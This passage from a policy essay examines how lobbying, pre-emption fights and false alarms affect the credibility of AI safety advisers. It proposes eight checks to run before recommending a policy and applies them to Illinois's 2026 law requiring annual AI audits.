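In December 2024, Leicht predicted that the opponents of SB 1047 would be more effective next time because they now knew each other and knew which arguments to use. Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns for light regulation of AI, launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and that it would help counter arguments for regulation by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

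The timing fits Leicht's account, but there are other explanations. One of the committee's two leaders was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee, and Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* argues that the AI industry copied Fairshake's methods. The cryptocurrency companies had organised without a bill like SB 1047 to provoke them. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, which supports the bill, attributes the opposition to the industry itself. Companies with this much money at stake would probably have organised against the first serious rule, whoever proposed it. SB 1047 may still have affected when they organised and which of them already knew each other.

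Supporters of regulation organised too. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three political committees, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the Public First network spent more than $63 million on the 2026 congressional elections and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. These figures aren't enough to tell which side had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

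Three state legislators who had written AI laws or bills ran for Congress. Wiener won, and so did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI act. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost a Democratic primary in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Even his defeat is weak evidence that the law hurt him, because Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the winner had been the presumptive nominee from the start.

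The spending also hurt Leading the Future. After the Bores race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation because the company's employees protested. The committee's only named Democratic funder later said he would not give again.

*The Flood* contains the most direct claim that politicians have stopped engaging. Leicht writes that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI. But he blames campaign money from both sides rather than a bad proposal, because the money turned every race it was spent on into a fight about AI.

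### Attempts to override state laws

The industry's main goal in Washington was *pre-emption*, a federal law that overrides state laws. If SB 1047 caused the campaign for pre-emption, the bill may have put at risk far more than SB 53 achieved.

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
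| Late 2025 | Pre-emption in the annual defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | Cannot itself override them |
| March 2026 | White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
| June 2026 | Draft bill with federal safety duties and a three-year freeze on state rules for AI development | Not law |
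| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat conflicting state laws as overridden | Still a proposal |

Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) covers the early attempts, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers most of the later ones.

The campaign probably did not depend on SB 1047. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Alan Butler (2025) traces the companies' complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws to the privacy law that Californians adopted in 2020. Butler runs the privacy group EPIC and opposes pre-emption, so he has no motive to excuse the companies. Federal officials also directed much of their effort at Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which dealt with quite different risks from SB 1047. The Justice Department went to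 court over the Colorado law, and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal covers laws like it.

Pre-emption even gave supporters of safety rules something to bargain with. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, told Roll Call that the main objection to the ten-year ban had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing." The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, therefore paired pre-emption with requirements for published safety plans and licensed audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), both the pre-emption and the requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

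Prominent safety groups rejected the draft anyway, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht worries that politicians who care about AI safety but disagree with these groups will now keep their ideas to themselves. The groups bet that waiting would get them better terms, and so far it has. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes and may withdraw over them.

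### When a party takes up the issue

In February 2025 Leicht thought that Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats closely enough to retaliate against it, but that Democrats didn't care enough about it to pass safety laws when they won. SB 1047 can't have done much to create that association, because it divided Democrats. A Democratic senator proposed the bill and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Biden's executive order is a more likely cause.

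Voters had not split in the same way. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI. By November 2026, two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* describes Democrats winning in places like Texas after campaigning against technology companies and their data centres.

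An association with Democrats that looked like a liability in 2025 had become an advantage less than two years later, and it could become a liability again when Republicans next win. An adviser can't do much about that, but some members of Congress are trying to keep the subject bipartisan. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus.

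### What false alarms do to later warnings

Researchers have studied the loss of credibility more carefully in disaster warnings than in policy advice. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows). In its regression model, a comparable tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The likely reason is that people who had experienced more false alarms were slower to take shelter, although the model doesn't measure how people responded to warnings.

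Other research on tornado warnings is mixed. In one analysis, a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted how residents responded to warnings, but not how common they thought false alarms were. People may respond to false alarms without keeping count of them, or some other difference between the counties may explain their responses.

Experiments with drivers conflict as well. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored sound warnings of road hazards once the experimenters added false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less as false alarms became more frequent, while others found little difference. In one study, false alarms even helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real hazard. Similarly, officials who have received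 some bad advice may check the next proposal more carefully.

People can also stop complying without losing trust. *Behavioral Fatigue* discusses reports that people stay at home after several needless evacuations from hurricanes, wildfires and mudslides, and notes that evacuating is extremely exhausting. Someone who stays home may believe the warning but be too exhausted to evacuate again.

Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to policy advice. A family learns within hours whether the tornado came, but an official may never learn whether a rejected AI law would have prevented any harm. And because tornado warnings in the United States come from one agency, these studies are evidence that a source can damage its own credibility, but they don't test whether bad advice from one source makes people stop believing another.

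### Radical groups and moderate ones

Researchers who study protest movements do look at effects on other groups, such as whether a movement's radical wing makes its moderates look reasonable or discredits them. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht writes, without giving figures, that much research finds a benefit to moderates as long as the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubts that the public would see them that way in AI safety, because campaigners and policy institutes often share funders and opponents would point that out.

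SB 1047 and SB 53 don't fit his view well. The same legislator wrote both bills, so the connection was obvious, yet SB 53, the more moderate one, passed. Legislators may care less about who is behind a bill than about what it would require. If so, an ambitious first bill can help a modest second one even when the two are openly linked. One pair of bills can't establish that, especially since the experts' report was published between them.

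### What silence costs

klevanoff's objection to waiting was that people who stay silent lose influence too. Leicht's own history of AI policy supports this. In 2023 politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met safety advocates repeatedly, and Leicht credits those meetings with the founding of the British AI Safety Institute and the first international AI safety summit. By 2025 politicians believed that they understood the subject and had much less use for outside experts. Advisers who had waited until then would have missed their best audience.

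Leicht thinks that instead of pushing for binding rules, advocates should have used those years to build and fund government institutes whose recommendations policymakers would later take seriously. An adviser can explain a technology to officials, or help them hire people who understand it, without recommending a law she hasn't checked.

Failing to warn can do more lasting damage to trust than a false alarm. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the feared eruption never came. The failures to warn before the eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism. The article suggests presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk instead of a prediction that can fail. Policy advisers can do the same by saying how likely they think a danger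 is, though Leicht's account of the pathogen warnings suggests that officials may forget the number.

Frank warnings do not necessarily put legislators off. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly by warning of the risk of human extinction. The same post cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The survey does not show that the warnings caused the fall. Some advocates worry that an adviser who plays down her concerns at a first meeting may exasperate the official when she comes back a year later with a far more alarming message.

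### How to find out

There is reasonably good evidence that a major proposal can create organised opposition that outlasts it, but not that the proposal's quality makes much difference. The evidence on whether officials discount an adviser after a mistake is weak, and the evidence on whether they discount the rest of her field consists almost entirely of insiders' impressions. For now, an adviser should treat *L* as a real harm but not assume that it is larger than the direct harm from a bad policy.

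An experiment could measure part of this effect. Researchers could give legislative staff a sound policy brief and ask whether they would meet its author. Some of the staff would first read about a proposal that had failed badly. For one group, the proposal would come from the same institute as the brief, for another from a different institute in the same field, and for a third from an unrelated field. If only the same institute's failure made staff less willing to meet the author, the damage would be limited to that institute. If a different institute's failure in the same field also had this effect, bad advice would be making policymakers less willing to listen to others in the field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of staff willing to meet, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group.

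Such an experiment would miss effects that build up over years, including organised opposition. To study these, researchers could compare states where legislators began with a broad AI bill and similar states where they began with a disclosure bill, recording which laws passed later, what companies spent on lobbying and which witnesses committees invited back. States that attempt broad bills probably already differ from the others, so the comparison would need many states. Researchers could answer the narrower question of whether SB 1047 helped prompt the founding of Leading the Future much faster, if the group's planning documents mention the bill among the reasons.

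## Checks to make before recommending a policy

An adviser can't know in advance how much influence she would lose if a proposal failed, but she can look for the kinds of mistake that spoiled earlier proposals. The order of the eight checks below matters because each one uses the results of those before it. For example, an opponent can criticise the adviser's reasoning only after she has written it down.

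| Check | Error it catches | Case where it would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down how the policy should work | A step that can't happen | The proposal that developers withdraw open models after release |
| 2. List who will respond, and how | Evasion and side effects | The 2022 chip controls, which Nvidia met with slower connections |
| 3. Search for considerations that would reverse the verdict | A large omitted effect | Corn ethanol and land clearing |
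| 4. Have an informed opponent review the draft | Wording that covers the wrong people | The 2013 definition of intrusion software |
| 5. Ask people who declined to propose it why they did | A known flaw that nobody published | None documented |
| 6. Rate effective reversibility | Harm that outlasts the policy | Export-grade encryption |
| 7. Choose the least committal instrument that would work | A heavier rule than the aim needs | The 2023 plan to license ordinary language models |
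| 8. State confidence and the findings that would lead to withdrawal | A promise or proposal with a hidden condition | Anthropic's promise to pause |

### How to carry them out

A policy's mechanism is the series of steps that lead from the rule to the result. For example, a company files a report, an official reads it, the official spots a danger, and the company fixes it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, all four will happen only about 41% of the time.

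To predict responses to a policy, the adviser can ask what the easiest way to comply would be for each affected party. 80,000 Hours gives the example of British hospitals that faced a penalty if patients waited more than four hours. Some asked ambulances to drive more slowly, so that patients spent the time on the road instead.

The adviser should list the considerations that would reverse her verdict and estimate how much each one matters. 80,000 Hours recommends using several models of the situation and preferring actions that look good on many of them, or very good on one and roughly neutral on the rest. An audit law might look good both to someone who fears catastrophe and to someone who mainly fears fraud, while a ban on large training runs looks good only to the first.

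The best person to argue against a proposed rule is someone it would directly affect. The adviser should ask that person what they would do on the day the rule took effect, and then check the answer, because they may have an interest in exaggerating.

People who considered the idea and dropped it are harder to find, because they rarely publish anything. 80,000 Hours advises against going ahead if a significant minority of informed people expect significant harm. It sees much less reason to stop if people merely find the idea useless. Suppose ten people judge a policy independently, with errors whose standard deviation equals the size of its true effect. If the adviser drops the policy when at least three of them think it harmful, she will drop nearly every harmful policy and about 20% of the good ones. If she drops it when even one of them thinks it harmful, she will drop 82% of the good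 ones.

Once an analyst has rated how reversible the policy is, she can compare it with other instruments. The least committal instrument is the easiest one to withdraw that would still achieve the aim. A voluntary code that everyone will ignore doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't achieve the aim.

Finally, the adviser should give officials a probability that the policy will work and name the findings that would make her withdraw the advice. If she does this before the policy starts, she will find it harder to explain away bad results later.

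### When to stop analysing

An adviser who stops as soon as the verdict is favourable will recommend too much, so she should fix the list of checks and a deadline before she knows the answer. After that, another month of work is worthwhile only if

*f* × *g* > *c*,

where *f* is the chance that the month's work reverses the verdict, *g* is the harm she would avoid by not recommending a bad policy, and *c* is the good lost through a month's delay.

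Suppose the month's delay costs $3 million. If a mistaken agency rule would do $53 million of harm before the agency dropped it, the delay is worthwhile if *f* is above about 6%. If the same rule were a law that stayed in force for two decades and did $840 million of harm, *f* would only need to be above 0.4%. Policies that are hard to undo therefore deserve much longer study. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends little vetting for a few university events and a lot for a major change to government policy.

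An adviser can use her own record to estimate the chance that another month of review would change her verdict. If none of her last twenty month-long reviews changed a verdict, about 5% is a reasonable guess, and she should raise it if reviewers of the current proposal are still finding large effects. If research can't settle the remaining question, the chance is close to zero however uncertain she is, and she should stop reviewing and consider proposing a trial.

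### Whether reviews improve judgements

Researchers have tested some of these methods, but not on policy advice. The clearest figures come from forecasting. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports on tournaments in which volunteers predicted world events for a programme sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, measured by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

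In a premortem, people assume that a plan has failed and explain why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that this lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other methods of criticism did. Lower confidence is an improvement if people were too confident, but it doesn't show that they would have made a better plan. Supporters of premortems often say that the method makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for an outcome. The claim goes back to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who examined how people explain events but did not test whether the explanations were correct.

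In adversarial review, the critic's sincerity seems to matter. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than one pretending to disagree. This favours sending a draft to an actual opponent instead of asking a colleague to act as one.

None of these studies tested policy recommendations, and policy advisers get much less feedback on their recommendations than tournament forecasters get on their forecasts. An institute could test the eight checks by applying them to a random half of its proposals, then asking outside reviewers to look for omitted effects in all of them without knowing which had been checked. If the reviewers found fewer omissions in the checked proposals, that would be some evidence that the checks help.

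### Issue advocates and honest brokers

An adviser who hasn't finished the checks by her deadline can still help officials. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished two roles experts can take when a decision involves deep uncertainty and conflicting values. An *issue advocate* uses evidence to narrow the choice towards one policy, while an *honest broker* widens or clarifies the choice so that the people responsible can decide according to their own values.

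If an official asked how to make AI companies' safety claims more trustworthy, an issue advocate might bring a draft bill for annual audits. An honest broker would present four options (audits, government inspectors, heavier penalties for false reports, and no new law) and explain what each would probably do. Brokering suits an adviser who hasn't finished her checks, or whose conclusion depends mainly on values that the official may not share. But doing it well takes more work, because the adviser has to analyze each option. A broker can also steer the choice by leaving an option off the list.

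*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used Pielke's distinction to interpret the evidence people send to American regulators. The researchers selected 40 federal dockets (the files in which an agency collects public comments) that dealt closely with AI and led to some government response. These contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed attachments under two pages, near-identical campaign letters and files they couldn't read, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy on 101 comments they had annotated by hand.

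In documents of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, government bodies about twice as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Individuals cited 38% fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About 42% of the research citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between groups.

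Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. Their data can't establish this, because they didn't record which policies each comment supported. A campaign group could cite fifty sources in favour of a single bill. Counting citations also misses first-hand knowledge. A security researcher could have exposed the flaw in the 2015 draft rule on intrusion software by describing an ordinary week's work in under two pages, with no citations.

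In that analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of the citations to a commenter's own organisation. These 38 included universities, companies and civil society groups. A long list of references may therefore contain less independent evidence than it appears to, whoever compiled it.

The study also doesn't show who influenced the regulators, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule and so gave Tran and colleagues no outcome to compare. They cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of an agency's references to comments came with no change to the binding text, and earlier research suggesting that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters. The groups that supply the most documents may therefore not be the ones regulators follow, and an adviser shouldn't count on the comment period to correct her mistakes.

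### An illustration: annual audits of AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual outside audits of the largest AI developers, with a law known as SB 315. Suppose an adviser in another state must decide in December 2026 whether to recommend copying the requirement. This example illustrates the procedure and is not a full assessment of the policy.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to large developers, defined by the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Starting in 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties. The company then publishes a redacted version of the report. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend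 on the result.

After two days of study, the adviser would probably recommend the law. AI companies now mostly vouch for their own safety, and outside auditors already check companies' financial accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors can examine secrets that a company has good reason not to publish. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that the Illinois House passed it by 110 votes to 0.

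A longer analysis would start with the weak step in the mechanism, where each company writes its own safety framework. The law lists topics the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity, but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the company keeps its own promises, so a company that promises little can pass.

Companies may respond to audits by promising less, because breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Suppose companies now carry out 70% of what they promise, and audits raise this to 95%. If they also cut their promises by more than about 26%, they will do less for safety than before. A company has to publish its reasons for any material change to its framework, which should discourage obvious cuts. But nobody knows how large the cuts would be, and their size could change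 whether the audits are worth recommending.

The industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Its members have an interest in avoiding audits, but supporters of audits share part of the concern. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become box-ticking exercises, and they want an accreditation scheme and a body that audits the auditors. They also say that only the highest of their four audit levels could rule out serious deception by the company, and that audits at that level aren't feasible yet. Their support for audits in general is less independent, because Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs an institute that promotes AI audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the institute's funders include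 the AI Underwriting Company, which might gain if audits became common.

Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, answered such doubts by saying that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Somebody will probably sign the reports, then, but his reply doesn't show that the audits will be reliable. The adviser should also ask legislators in California why they passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026 without requiring any company to hire one. If the reason was industry lobbying, she will have learned little about the merits of a requirement. If it was a shortage of competent auditors, her state would have the same problem.

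The strongest argument against copying the Illinois law is that an identical audit in another state would mostly produce the same report twice, however good the audits are. Illinois already covers the same few companies, and they will have to publish their reports online. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that California, New York and Illinois have effectively created a national compliance standard. A second audit law could serve as a backup if Illinois repealed its own or a court struck it down. The court ruling is a real possibility because the Justice Department announced a task force in November 2026 to coordinate its civil lawsuits over AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. But a ruling against one state's audits would probably threaten the other's too.

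The requirement would be moderately hard to undo. The Illinois provisions have no expiry date, although a state agency must recommend any needed changes every year from January 2029. Mistakes could take a long time to notice, because a clean report could mean either that the company was careful or that the auditor was careless. But little harm would remain if the state stopped requiring audits.

Some options require less commitment. One is internal auditing, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines, but a company's own auditors can't replace outsiders if the aim is to check the company's word. A state could also require an audit report from any AI company that wants a state contract, and drop the condition from the next contract if it proved useless. It could also help pay for auditing standards. Congress may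 eventually set these standards. In September 2026, the Illinois attorney general, who enforces SB 315, joined 25 others in asking Congress for federal oversight of safety testing (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026).

The adviser might therefore recommend the contract condition and money for standards, and advise against copying the Illinois requirement until its first results arrive. She might be 80% confident that an identical law would add little, but only 60% confident that the Illinois audits will do more good than harm. Both figures are invented for the example, but a real adviser should give her own, along with a list like this one:

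| Finding | Change in the advice |
|---|---|
| Illinois audits reveal serious failures that companies had not reported | Recommend a state audit law as a backup |
| Companies' frameworks become vaguer before 2028 | Recommend minimum safety standards before any audit |
| Two auditors examine the same company and disagree | Recommend accreditation first |
| Audits are clean, but serious incidents continue | Withdraw support for private audits and consider government inspectors |
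| Illinois repeals its law for reasons unrelated to the results | Reconsider copying it |

She can start looking before 2028. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so she can save the current versions now and later compare them with the ones the first Illinois auditors will check.
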